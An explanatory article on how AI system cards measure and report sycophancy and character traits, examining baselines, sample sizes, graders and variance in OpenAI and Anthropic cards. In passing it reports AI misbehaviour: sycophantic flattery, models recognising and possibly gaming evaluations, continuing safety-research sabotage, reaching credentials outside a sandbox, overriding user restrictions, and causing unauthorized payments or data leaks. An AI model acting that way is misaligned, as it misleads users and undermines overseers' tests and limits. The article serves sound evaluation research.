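# Judging reported rates of sycophancy and character traits in AI system cards: baselines, sample sizes and variance

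## How a system card arrives at a sycophancy rate

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots, usually publish a system card when they release a new model, reporting how they tested it and what they found. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both publish system cards. Microsoft puts similar information in its Transparency Notes, according to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), a paper on what system cards should contain. The paper treats the model card, which describes one model's details and intended use, as part of the larger system card.

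Much of a typical system card covers dangers such as help with biological weapons, but some of it covers traits closer to character, of which sycophancy is the best known. Sycophancy means telling users what pleases them, through agreement, praise or validation, at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI and Anthropic have both claimed that their newer models do less of it. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) write in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that these claims still need independent evaluation. To judge such a claim, a reader first needs to know how the developer got the number.

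An update to GPT-4o, a model then running in ChatGPT, gave OpenAI a reason to start publishing such numbers. OpenAI released the update in late April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledged that the new version had been "overly flattering or agreeable". A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the automated tests had generally looked good and that users in a small trial seemed to like the model. A few expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test that tracked sycophancy. Three months later the company released GPT-5, and OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes a short section on sycophancy with a four-row table.

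### From prompts to a number

To produce such a figure, a developer chooses a set of prompts (messages to the model) and collects the model's replies. A second language model, the grading model, then scores each reply for whether, or how strongly, it shows the trait. The developer averages the scores.

*Ask Don't Tell*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), publicly documents the whole process. The researchers wrote yes/no questions about hobbies, social relationships, mental health and medical topics. They then turned the questions into statements with the same content, in ten variants that differed in how certain the user sounded and whether the user spoke in the first person. They gave all the questions and statements to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had two grading models score every reply against a detailed rubric.

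AISI found that questions drew almost no sycophancy, while statements of the same claim scored 24 percentage points higher on the graders' scale. Statements with "I am convinced" drew more sycophancy than those with "I believe". A developer could therefore change its sycophancy figure substantially by changing the mix of questions and statements, without changing the model. Topic had only a small effect on the score, while the tested model and especially the grading model had a much larger one.

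The grading model also needs a definition of sycophancy, and researchers have not agreed on one. Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. Some 94% of the experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but they disagreed substantially about which behaviors count. Of the 24 behaviors in the survey, dropping a correct answer when the user pushes back got the highest rating. Conveying deference through tone and avoiding criticism were rated close to neutral. Tests built on different definitions can give contradictory results. SycEval, a benchmark that checks whether a model gives way to factual rebuttals, ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it covers. ELEPHANT, which looks at validation and indirectness in personal advice, ranks Gemini as the least sycophantic of the models it covers.

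Some researchers calculate sycophancy rates without asking the grader to judge sycophancy. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) uses a grading model only to record what the assistant commits to in its first reply and at a later turn, after the user has applied pressure. The researchers then compute rates from those records. This leaves less room for how the grader interprets flattery to affect the result, though a test based on changes of position will presumably miss a model that keeps its position but praises the user excessively.

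A reported rate depends on the prompts, trait definition, grading model and settings used to produce it. One fixed combination of these is a test version. Changing any of them creates a new version, whose figures may not be comparable with the old ones.

The averaging step can produce two different kinds of number. If the grader answers yes or no for each reply, the average is a trait rate, the share of responses or conversations that show the trait. If the grader gives marks on a scale, say from 1 to 10, the average is a trait score, which describes how strongly the trait shows. On a scale from 0 to 1, a model could average 0.1 because one reply in ten is grovelling or because all ten are a little too warm, and users would experience these quite differently.

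### Fixed prompts and live traffic

Developers can run the procedure on a fixed set of prompts, which OpenAI calls an offline evaluation, or on live conversations with real users. Fixed prompts let developers test two models on the same messages, which makes a difference in their rates easier to attribute to the models. But developers choose these messages, often because they provoke sycophancy, so the resulting rate does not measure how often users encounter it.

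Measuring sycophancy in live conversations comes closer to showing how a model behaves in ordinary use, but the developer can't control what people talk about. Anthropic sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, kept roughly 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and used an automatic classifier to pick out those in which people sought personal guidance. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic says the classifier judged sycophancy by whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. In the same passage, it reports sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. If more people had asked about spirituality that spring, the overall rate would have been higher even with the same model.

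An A/B test solves part of this problem. The company gives the new model to some users and the old one to others over the same period, so that the mix of topics is roughly the same for both. The match is imperfect after the first message, because people respond to the model's replies and the two sets of conversations become less alike.

### The GPT-5 table, line by line

The table in the GPT-5 card combines both kinds of measurement. Lower is better throughout.

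| Model | Messages used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, the baseline | Fixed prompts | 0.145 |
| gpt-5-main | Fixed prompts | 0.052 |
| gpt-5-thinking | Fixed prompts | 0.040 |
| gpt-5-main | Live traffic, in early A/B tests against GPT-4o | −0.69 (free users), −0.75 (paid users) |

The 0.145 for GPT-4o could be a rate or a score. In a sentence about training in the card, OpenAI writes that it assigned each response "a score reflecting the level of sycophancy", and it then describes the models as "scoring" 0.145 and 0.052. In its launch post of the same day, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), OpenAI reports that sycophantic replies fell "from 14.5% to less than 6%", which is a rate. Both descriptions fit if the grader could only answer yes or no. It is probably safer to read the figure as a percentage of replies, as OpenAI does in the post, but the card is ambiguous.

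The two documents also describe the prompts differently. The card describes a fixed set of messages that "resemble production traffic and could elicit a bad response" (production traffic is what ordinary users send), while the launch post describes prompts "specifically designed to elicit sycophantic responses". One set of prompts could just about fit both descriptions. Under either description, 14.5% is not the share of ordinary ChatGPT replies that were sycophantic in the summer of 2025.

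The second row gives the score for gpt-5-main, the fast model that succeeded GPT-4o, as 0.052. OpenAI calls this "nearly 3x better", but the sentence making that claim lists the two scores in the wrong order. Read literally, it assigns the worse score to the new model, while the table shows the correct scores.

The 0.040 in the third row is for gpt-5-thinking, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Near the start of the card, OpenAI says it compares gpt-5-thinking with its predecessor, OpenAI o3, and gpt-5-main with GPT-4o. The sycophancy table has no row for o3, so readers can see that gpt-5-thinking did better than GPT-4o, but not whether OpenAI's reasoning models became less sycophantic from one generation to the next.

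The last row is the easiest to misread because its figures, −0.69 and −0.75, are relative changes. In early A/B tests, on a random sample of assistant responses, sycophancy was 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI does not give the starting prevalence, so readers can't tell how common sycophancy still is. A 69% fall could take it from 10% of replies to about 3%, or from 1% to about 0.3%. There is no live figure for gpt-5-thinking. The live falls are about as large as the offline one, and this agreement is the best evidence in the section because a lucky choice of test prompts could not have produced both.

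According to the text above the table, OpenAI used its sycophancy score as a reward signal in training. It rated the model's replies during training and adjusted the model to make the better-rated ones more likely. If the same grader later produced the published figures, the model had already been trained to do well on that grader, and the figures may understate its sycophancy. OpenAI does not say whether it was the same grader. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the card, calls the change a large improvement for now but warns that training against obvious sycophancy may teach a model the kind that people fail to notice.

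### What the sycophancy section leaves out

OpenAI does not say how many prompts are behind the offline figures or how many responses it sampled from live traffic. It gives no confidence interval, the range that shows how far chance in the choice of prompts could have shifted a result, and does not say whether it ran the test more than once. It also does not provide the grading instructions, any check of the grader against human judges, or any figure for how sycophantic people are in the same conversations.

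OpenAI gives nearly all of these details for other tests in the same card. For factual errors, it had people check its grader and found 75% agreement, and for a related test it prints the full grading prompts in an appendix. It reports that its monitor for deception was right in 81% of the cases it flagged and caught 84% of the deceptive ones. In a blind comparison of how safely two models handled requests to plan violent attacks, experts preferred gpt-5-thinking to o3 65.1% of the time, with a 95% interval of 63.7% to 66.5%. For a 108-question biology test, OpenAI recruited 19 scientists with doctorates and gives their median score, 42%. The sycophancy test was new, which may explain the thinner reporting, and OpenAI may well have computed intervals that it did not publish.

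The contrast is sharpest in the results on disallowed content, such as hate speech or advice on committing crimes, where OpenAI sorts the differences between models by whether chance could explain them. It calls gpt-5-main's improvements over GPT-4o on illicit requests statistically significant, meaning too large to attribute plausibly to chance. It attributes declines in three other categories, including harassment, to "natural noise in the evaluation", and acknowledges that two further declines, in threatening hate and sexual exploitation, are significant. For sycophancy it reports only "meaningful improvement", which describes how much a change matters, and a change that looks important can still be noise. A test of respectable size would probably confirm the drop from 0.145 to 0.052, but the gap between 0.052 and 0.040 may be too small to confirm.

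### Five questions to ask of a reported reduction

The gaps in the GPT-5 table turn up wherever developers publish figures like these, and five questions cover most of them.

1. Was the test the same for both models? Within the GPT-5 table it seems to have been, since OpenAI describes a fixed set of messages. The question gets harder when someone sets a figure from one card beside a figure from another, because the developer may have changed the prompts or the grader in between.

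2. Which baseline did the developer use? The baseline is the figure that a result is compared with, and it can come from an earlier model, another developer's model, or people. OpenAI chose "the most recent GPT-4o model", which was presumably not the version it had withdrawn in April. That speaks in its favor, as the withdrawn version would probably have made the improvement look bigger.

3. How many prompts were there? This number is the sample size. A rate of 0.052 could stand for 52 sycophantic replies in 1,000 or for about 5 in 100, and in the second case a couple of replies going the other way would change the result visibly.

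4. How much variance is there? Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same test on the same model can give a different result the next day. The spread between such repeats is the run-to-run variance. It is separate from the luck of which prompts the developer picked, and an interval can cover one and miss the other. OpenAI warns of this in its tests of dangerous capabilities, where its intervals reflect only repeated attempts at the same problems and can be too narrow when the dataset is very small.

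5. What level do people show? Friends and colleagues flatter each other too, and a rate of zero may be neither achievable nor desirable. ELEPHANT, the personal-advice benchmark, compares models with answers collected from people. Nothing in the GPT-5 table shows whether 5.2% is more or less than a tactful human adviser would score on the same messages.

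## What recent system cards state and leave out

The GPT-5 card, from August 2025, answers few of these five questions about sycophancy, but developers have published many cards since. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, dated May 28, answers most of them at least in part. It gives a sample size, 95% intervals, a comparison with earlier models and a definition of sycophancy. Readers still can't get a sycophancy rate from it because of how the test works.

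### Inside the automated behavioral audit

Anthropic gets its sycophancy and character scores from an automated behavioral audit, in which one model stages scenarios for the tested model and another grades the transcripts. The audit uses about 1,300 scenario descriptions, largely written by hand, which Anthropic calls seed instructions. An investigator model receives one seed and plans how to carry it out. It can write the system prompt (the standing instructions that a business gives a chatbot), speak as the user, make up tools and their results, and insert turns that the tested model never wrote. It can also rewind or restart, so one investigation may contain dozens of separate conversations. Some scenarios run on real, isolated computers, and some of those continue work sessions from inside Anthropic.

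For Opus 4.8, Anthropic used two investigators: Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and a variant of Claude Opus 4.7 without safeguards, which it expected to be good at drawing out misuse. Both pursued every seed, for a total of about 2,600 investigations per tested model. Anthropic reports that the two investigators generally agree, and that no model did significantly better than another with one investigator but significantly worse with the other. This is a fairly lenient standard, because a difference that is significant with one investigator and disappears with the other would still meet it.

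The grading model scores each investigation on several dozen metrics, and the published score for a metric is the average over all 2,600 or so investigations. The seeds cover attempts at misuse, opportunities for the model to misbehave on its own, routine use and stranger exploratory settings. Many of them presumably give the model little occasion to flatter anyone, which dilutes the average. If one scenario in ten invites sycophancy, and a new model halves its score in those scenarios from 4 to 2 while every other scenario stays at 1, the overall score falls only from 1.3 to 1.1. A small difference in the average can therefore hide a large one in the scenarios that invite sycophancy, and a low average is weak evidence that a model avoids flattering users who want it.

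Anthropic plots the audit scores in bar charts without printing the values. The scale goes up to 10, and according to the captions, lower numbers mean "a lower rate or severity". These trait scores combine how often a behavior occurs with how bad it is, so readers can't convert them into a share of conversations.

The captions also include a warning that the vertical axis often stops well short of 10. A gap of 0.2 takes up 2% of the height of a chart that runs from 0 to 10, but 10% if the chart runs from 0 to 2. Shortening the axis makes small differences look bigger, but it stretches the error bars by the same factor, so it doesn't change whether two intervals overlap. Because the charts have no printed values, readers have to use the axis labels to judge the size of a difference.

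### How Anthropic defines sycophancy and character

Below each chart, Anthropic defines each metric in about a line. Sycophancy is "Unprompted excessive praise or validation of bad ideas". A separate metric, encouragement of user delusion, covers extreme cases where the user is losing touch with reality. Publishing a definition improves on the GPT-5 card, but the sycophancy definition doesn't mention dropping a correct answer when the user pushes back, which experts in the survey by Ye and colleagues rated the most clearly sycophantic behavior. A grader might or might not count that as validating a bad idea. The grading model's full instructions would settle this, but the definitions under the charts are probably much shorter than those instructions.

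Anthropic groups sycophancy with deception, evasiveness and important omissions under "misleading users". In the accompanying text, it claims a significant improvement over Opus 4.7 on most aspects of honesty and over Mythos Preview on some, but doesn't list which aspects. To see whether sycophancy is among them, readers have to find its panel in the chart and compare the error bars.

Eight further metrics describe character, including warmth, intellectual depth, support for the user's autonomy and "fun or funny behavior". Anthropic tries to distinguish warmth from sycophancy by defining warmth as a positive attitude toward the user by default, even when the model disagrees. It is unclear whether a grading model can make that distinction. Admirable behavior is defined as "Wise or prosocial behavior", which leaves the grader to decide nearly everything about what qualifies.

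Character drift means losing desirable traits during very long interactions. The definition doesn't specify a length, and the score probably depends on how long the investigators' conversations ran. In a footnote, Anthropic says it has no clear measure of whether Opus 4.8 is its most stable model in the subtler aspects of character across different tasks. Overall, Anthropic judges that the model's character appears broadly consistent with the company's goals, somewhat more so than that of Opus 4.7.

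Behavior consistency measures how similarly a model behaves across re-runs of the same or similar scenarios, and Anthropic finds that it has risen as its models have become more capable. It doesn't measure how much the sycophancy score would change if Anthropic ran the whole audit again. The two investigations per seed don't isolate that variation either, because they differ in the investigator as well as by chance. Anthropic also doesn't say beside the charts how it calculated the intervals, which matters because every seed counts twice in the average.

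### Other evidence in the Opus 4.8 card

Anthropic also collected comments from people inside and outside the company who used early versions of Opus 4.8. "Mild sycophancy" was a recurring theme, along with overconfidence and argumentativeness about facts. Anthropic says that not all of this feedback agrees with its measured trends, though it sees no important contradiction. It does not say how many users commented or how many complained of sycophancy, so readers can't compare this feedback with the chart.

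A second test assesses character using Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how the company wants Claude to behave. On 8 of the test's 15 dimensions, Opus 4.8 is the strongest model Anthropic has measured, and it at least matches the strongest on the other 7. Anthropic calls these investigations preliminary and expects the test to change, so later scores may come from a different version.

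Another problem is that Opus 4.8 can often tell a test from real use. Anthropic showed it a sample of audit transcripts and 89 real sessions from inside the company, and asked it to rate how likely each was to be synthetic. The model easily told the fully simulated sessions from the real ones. It had more trouble with sessions that continued real coding work on a real computer, but those are quite different from the personal conversations where sycophancy is a concern. In independent tests, AISI found that Opus 4.8 could distinguish real data from synthetic reproductions of the same tasks with 79% accuracy, up from 68% for Opus 4.7.

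A model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere. Anthropic calls the finding concerning, but is somewhat reassured by experiments in which suppressing the model's internal signs of test awareness changed its behavior only modestly. The problem seems to be growing. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's November models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, voiced suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model. A confidence interval doesn't account for differences between a model's behavior in tests and elsewhere, because it only describes what would happen in more tests of the same kind.

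In an unusual check on its own reporting, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview access to many of the company's internal Slack channels and asked whether the draft of the alignment section, which contains the audit, misrepresented anything or left out important concerns. The model replied that the draft was broadly accurate but listed several places where it could better reflect internal discussion. One was the lack of any test for whether the model merely plays along in training, and Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements of this. A Claude model reviewing Anthropic's account of another Claude model is not an outside audit. Its published comments don't cover sycophancy or sample sizes, but they do show some of what the company itself thought was missing.

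### Petri, a test that works across developers

Anthropic designed its audit for Claude models, so it is of little use for comparing Claude with ChatGPT. For that purpose, the Opus 4.8 card includes results from Petri, an open-source package released by Anthropic and now maintained by Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit. Like the audit, Petri uses an investigator, simulated scenarios and grading models. Meridian and AISI ran version 3.0 for the comparison.

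The Petri run used 346 seed instructions, about a quarter as many as the internal audit. Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 served as investigators. Both models and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then graded every transcript, and the published score is the average of the three grades, again with a 95% interval. The six metrics include sycophancy and encouragement of user delusion, but not warmth, character drift or the other character metrics. Anthropic describes the six definitions as roughly the same as those in its own audit.

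Using three graders from rival companies partly addresses the common worry that a developer's grading model may favor the developer's own style. If one grader favors Claude, the other two reduce its effect on the average. But an average can also hide disagreement, since grades of 2, 2 and 2 have the same mean as 1, 1 and 4. The description also doesn't specify whether both investigators pursued every seed, as in the internal audit, or divided the seeds between them, so the number of investigations per model could be 692 or 346.

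Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 appears to be the best-aligned publicly available model on nearly all of the six metrics, and that it generally does as well as Mythos Preview or better. This claim is more credible than one based on the internal audit alone, because outsiders ran the test and anyone can inspect the scenarios. However, developers can train on public scenarios, deliberately or by accident. Petri also simulates every user and every tool, which Anthropic acknowledges makes realistic interactions especially hard to stage.

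### The GPT-6 Astra card

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, first published on September 3, 2026, makes some of the same improvements in reporting on other areas of safety. It reports the share of a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) that the model refused, with 95% intervals and comparisons to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 Thinking. For tests with images, the card reports a small decline in handling hateful content and says it is not statistically significant.

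OpenAI also discloses that it built its main safety benchmarks around cases where its existing models were not yet responding well, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. It writes that lower refusal rates for the two older models on the jailbreak prompts are to be expected, since the attackers wrote those prompts to defeat earlier models. The same warning applies to sycophancy. If a developer collects the prompts that drew the worst flattery from its old model, a new model will tend to look better on them even if it is just as sycophantic overall, because nobody selected the prompts for the new model's worst responses.

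OpenAI warns that scores in earlier cards are generally not comparable with new ones unless they appear in the same table, because its policies, graders and datasets change over time. Even the figures for older models in the new table may come from later versions of those models. The difference between a sycophancy score in a recent OpenAI card and the 0.052 in the GPT-5 card is therefore not reliable evidence of progress.

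Cards can also change after publication. By the end of September, OpenAI had revised the Astra card on three dates. It corrected the scores on a health benchmark after finding a misconfiguration, removed a comparison plot that it considered confusing, and added results from updated versions of some alignment tests. Anyone quoting a figure from a card should note the version's date.

In the card's overview, OpenAI reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The sample is large, but the overview gives only the relative change, as the GPT-5 card did for live traffic.

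### The cards side by side

The table shows what the two cards report and lists other cards that a full comparison would need. For Google, xAI and Meta, it names the newest entries in Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that presents system cards as trading cards. Items marked "unchecked" may still appear in the developer's card.

| Card and test | Sample size | Interval | Repeated runs | Earlier model | Human comparison | Definition given |
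|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, behavioral audit | About 1,300 seeds, about 2,600 investigations per model | 95% | Two investigations per seed, by different investigators | Opus 4.7, Mythos Preview | None with these results | About a line per metric |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Petri 3.0 | 346 seeds per model | 95% | Not stated | Mythos Preview, plus other developers' models | None with these results | Roughly as in the audit |
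| GPT-6 Astra, fixed jailbreaks (not sycophancy) | Unchecked | 95% | Unchecked | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 Thinking | Unchecked | Share of attacks refused |
| GPT-6 Astra, sycophancy or character | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked |
| Claude 4 | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked |
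| Claude Opus 5.5 | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (November 2026) | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, xAI's Grok 4.6, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked |

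Anthropic published counts, intervals and results for earlier models with its character scores for Opus 4.8, so the criticism that developers leave these out is too sweeping. The criticism holds better for human comparisons and repeated runs. Anthropic gives no human score beside its sycophancy results, and no figure for how much they would change if it repeated the audit. Too many of the table's entries are unfilled to rank developers or establish what is normal in the industry.

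### Missing counts

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reviewed nine public disclosures by AI developers and found only one yes-or-no harm rate reported with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator. None of the disclosures reported what Kaur calls the dependence structure, which is how much results tend to agree across related prompts or across repeated answers to the same prompt.

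In its 2023 card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. Kaur calculated a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not say how many of those were harmful, so readers can't work out the rate per response, which is the rate users would care about. On one of the four prompts, about half of the model's responses were harmful. Five responses to the same prompt give less information than responses to five unrelated prompts.

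Kaur's finding is limited to harm rates, and Kaur doesn't claim to have examined sycophancy or character. Kaur calls the review preliminary and promises a fuller audit elsewhere. The preprint comes from APIsec Research Labs, the research group of a security company. The nine documents are also old for this field. They cover two generations each of OpenAI's GPT-4 line, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and three of Claude. The newest is the Claude 4 card of May 2025, the only card in the table that Kaur reviewed.

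Kaur's first test needs some adjustment for the Opus 4.8 audit, because an average of grades out of 10 has no numerator the way a yes-or-no rate does. The nearest equivalent would be the distribution of grades, or the share of investigations that scored above some fixed mark, but Anthropic prints neither beside its charts.

Anthropic reports more about dependence between results than Kaur found in the older documents, though less than a reader needs. It states that two investigators pursue each seed and that one investigation can contain dozens of conversations, so readers can tell which results belong together but not how strongly they resemble each other.

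In its contribution to the same card, AISI describes a test that gave the model the beginning of an attempt to sabotage safety research and checked whether it would continue. Opus 4.8 continued 1% of the time and Opus 4.7 never did, a difference that AISI considers "likely within noise". That seems reasonable, but the passage doesn't give the number of attempts, so readers can't check it.

When a report gives the number of scenarios tested, readers can judge whether a difference in rates could be due to chance. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic ran its recent models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weak sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain a model. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them and Opus 5.5 in 3.3%. With 1,800 scenarios, that is about 56 against 59, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Mythos 5.1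 did it in 21%, or about 378 scenarios, so Mythos 5.2 clearly behaves differently from it in this sandbox.

Kaur still argues that calling safety benchmarks nearly worthless is an overcorrection, and that a test of modest size can establish a good deal about fairly common behavior. Sycophancy is common in that sense, with reported rates of 5% or 9% in some tests. Better reporting would therefore be worthwhile, and most of it takes little work, since the developer already has the counts.

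### Thin cards and rival testers

Other critics object that a card covers too little. In *GPT-5.6*, one of his detailed newsletter reviews of system cards, Zvi Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card "a light read" by his standards and complains that it lacks many things found in an Anthropic card, particularly the kind of alignment work that Anthropic does. He still found enough in it to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol tends to override users' restrictions and has a problem with lying.

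The table somewhat supports his complaint, since the Opus 4.8 card has a broad audit with dozens of defined metrics, including sycophancy. It can't show that OpenAI's current cards are thin, because it doesn't cover GPT-5.6 and most of the entries for OpenAI's newer models are open. Free Systems lists the GPT-6 Astra card at 28,000 words, and OpenAI reports a new suite of alignment tests in it. Length is a poor guide in any case, because a reader would learn more about sycophancy from a short table with counts and intervals than from twenty pages of commentary.

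Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objects that Anthropic doesn't make clear what biology score would cross its next risk threshold. A similar objection applies to sycophancy. If a developer calls a fall in the score meaningful, it would help readers to know what size of fall it would have considered meaningless, preferably stated before the results came in. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credits OpenAI with plainly reporting that jailbreak resistance got worse during development. He expects tests to become more misleading as models get better at recognizing them, so he takes similar scores from one model to the next as a sign that the newer model has got worse. That may be too pessimistic, but a flat score doesn't prove that nothing has changed.

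Free Systems aims to make gaps in reporting easier to find by inviting readers to compare models and assess the evidence for their safety. Its index covers 28 cards from nine developers, including nine cards from OpenAI, seven from Anthropic and one from xAI. These counts depend on what the site chose to include as well as what developers published, so they aren't evidence of a gap by themselves. The index is a starting point for looking into how cards report sycophancy, but it can't confirm or refute what Kaur found.

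Laboratories could also run their tests on each other's models, which would show whether a result depends on the developer's own choices. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results that August. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, the tests covered sycophancy, and Claude models were more cautious about misuse than several of OpenAI's but still regularly sycophantic, sometimes to the point of confirming delusions. Both companies stressed that the scenarios were artificial.

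A company testing a rival's model has no reason to make it look good but may have reasons to make it look bad. A test tuned to the company's own models may also miss behaviors of the rival's. The Petri comparison avoids part of this problem because outsiders run a public test on everyone's models. Its 346 seeds cover sycophancy and five other metrics, so a developer that wanted to show a reduction in sycophancy specifically would do better to give such outsiders a larger set of prompts written to test for it.

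## Checking that both models were given the same test

Anthropic has published two different harmless-response rates for Claude Sonnet 4. In the May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4 responded harmlessly to 98.99% of requests that broke its usage policy (1.01% harmful). Four months later, in the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, it reported 98.22% for Sonnet 4 (1.78% harmful). The margins of error don't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. The first test covered several languages and the second only English, and Anthropic had also strengthened and standardized its tests in between. Anthropic doesn't say which change moved the figure.

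Sonnet 4.5 gave harmful responses 0.71% of the time on the second version. Comparing that with the 1.01% in the older card gives a fall of 30%. But the older model's rate on the second version was 1.78%, so the fall on the same version was 60%. The mismatched comparison understates the improvement by half, and in other cases a mismatch will exaggerate an improvement.

These figures concern harmful requests, but the same check works for sycophancy. A reader can compare the older model's figures in the old and new cards. If they differ by more than the margins of error allow, either the test has changed or the developer has updated the model, and the figure in the old card is no longer a usable baseline.

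### An invented example

Suppose a developer's old model gives sycophantic replies to 12% of the prompts in an old test and 8% of the prompts in a new one. The developer's new model does so on 6% of the prompts in the new test. The developer announces that sycophancy has halved, but this compares results from two different tests. On the new test, the rate fell from 8% to 6%.

| Invented figures | Old test | New test |
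|---|---|---|
| Old model | 12% | 8% |
| New model | Not run | 6% |

The reported rate falls from 12% to 6%, a drop of 50%. When both models are given the new test, the rate falls from 8% to 6%, a drop of 25%. Of the six percentage points in the reported drop, four come from the change of test and two from the change of model.

The remedy is to run the old model on the new test and publish the 8%. This usually takes little work because the test already exists, but it has to happen while the old model is still available. Running the new model on the old test as well is better still. If the new model scores 9% there, the fall is 25% on both tests, so the choice of test doesn't matter. If it scores 11%, the fall on the old test is only 8%, and the new test may happen to concentrate on situations that the developer has fixed. If it scores 3%, the fall on the old test is 75%, which might be a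 sign that the old prompts had leaked into the training data.

### What can change between two cards

The most obvious possible difference is in the prompts. In AISI's experiment with questions and statements, phrasing alone produced a gap of 24 percentage points. The mix of scenarios has a similar effect in a broad audit. In the earlier example, one scenario in ten invites sycophancy and the model averages 1.3. If the developer doubled the audit by adding coding scenarios that each score 1, the average would drop to 1.15 without any change to the model.

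Definitions change too, sometimes by a few words. In the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic defined encouragement of user delusion as extreme sycophancy "involving dangerous decisions and more vulnerable users". By the Opus 4.8 card, it had changed this to extreme sycophancy "involving broader disconnection from reality". A model that encourages a user to put their savings into a hopeless business could count under the first definition but not the second, because the user is making a dangerous decision but hasn't lost touch with reality. OpenAI mentions in its GPT-6 Astra card that it now tracks 11 categories of misaligned behavior instead of 6, which gives a monitor more reasons to flag the same behavior.

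Changing the grading model, or the rule for turning grades into a score, can also change the figure. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, tends to reward longer replies. GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower than GPT-5.5 before OpenAI corrected for length (55.6 against 58.4) and slightly higher afterwards (57.0 against 56.5). OpenAI published both sets of scores, and because the replies were the same, the reversal came from the scoring rule.

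In an automated audit, the investigator model writes the user's messages during the conversation, so two models receive different messages even if they share every seed instruction. How convincing the user seems also depends on the investigator. Anthropic describes a clumsy test of political sycophancy in which the simulated user kept stating a strong opinion and then switching to the opposite one. Sonnet 4.5 objected that people don't change their minds that way and added, "I think you're testing me". A better investigator might well have drawn more sycophancy from the same model. In the final audit for the Sonnet 4.5 system card, Anthropic used a filter that rejected obviously unrealistic messages before the tested model saw them. The filter raised measured misaligned behavior by about 5% and reduced signs that the model suspected a test by about 25%. Anthropic gives no separate figure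 for sycophancy.

The system prompt can change results a great deal. In OpenAI's simulated workplace tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol caused a harmful side effect, such as an unauthorized payment or a data leak, 18.8% of the time. With instructions on when to ask the user for approval, that rate fell to 8.0%. Astra's rate fell much less, from 3.4% to 3.0%. Astra's rate was therefore 82% lower than Sol's without the instructions and about 63% lower with them. Syco-bench, a public benchmark of how much models flatter and defer to users, tests each model with and without the system prompt from its developer's chat product. If a card doesn't say which of the two setups it used, readers can't check that two models were given the same test.

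Finally, many models can answer immediately or reason at length first, and the choice of mode can change the results. In the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4 responded harmfully to 2.54% of harmful requests in standard mode and 1.03% with extended thinking. The rates for Sonnet 4.5 were 0.84% and 0.57%. Comparing Sonnet 4 in standard mode to Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking would give a fall of 78%, but the fall is 45% when both use extended thinking. Anthropic lists the two modes in separate columns, so this mistake is easy to avoid.

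### Anthropic's sycophancy tests, from Claude 4 to Opus 4.8

Anthropic has written about sycophancy in its system cards for more than a year, but it has changed how it measures sycophancy so much that the results don't form a single series.

The Claude 4 card gives no overall sycophancy rate. In many of the checks in Anthropic's automated audit, the investigator presented a controversial view, asked for the model's position, then rewound the conversation and presented the opposite view to see whether the answer changed. Anthropic gave no score for these checks, but reported "remarkable consistency". In separate conversations, simulated users claimed supernatural abilities or promoted conspiracy theories. Claude nearly always pushed back, though it sometimes gave way when the user insisted.

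Anthropic also repeated an experiment that Sharma and colleagues published in 2023. It measures how much a user's hints change a model's accuracy, and how much warmer its feedback becomes when the user claims to have written the text. Opus 4 behaved much like earlier models, with a slight tendency to reject correct answers that the user doubted.

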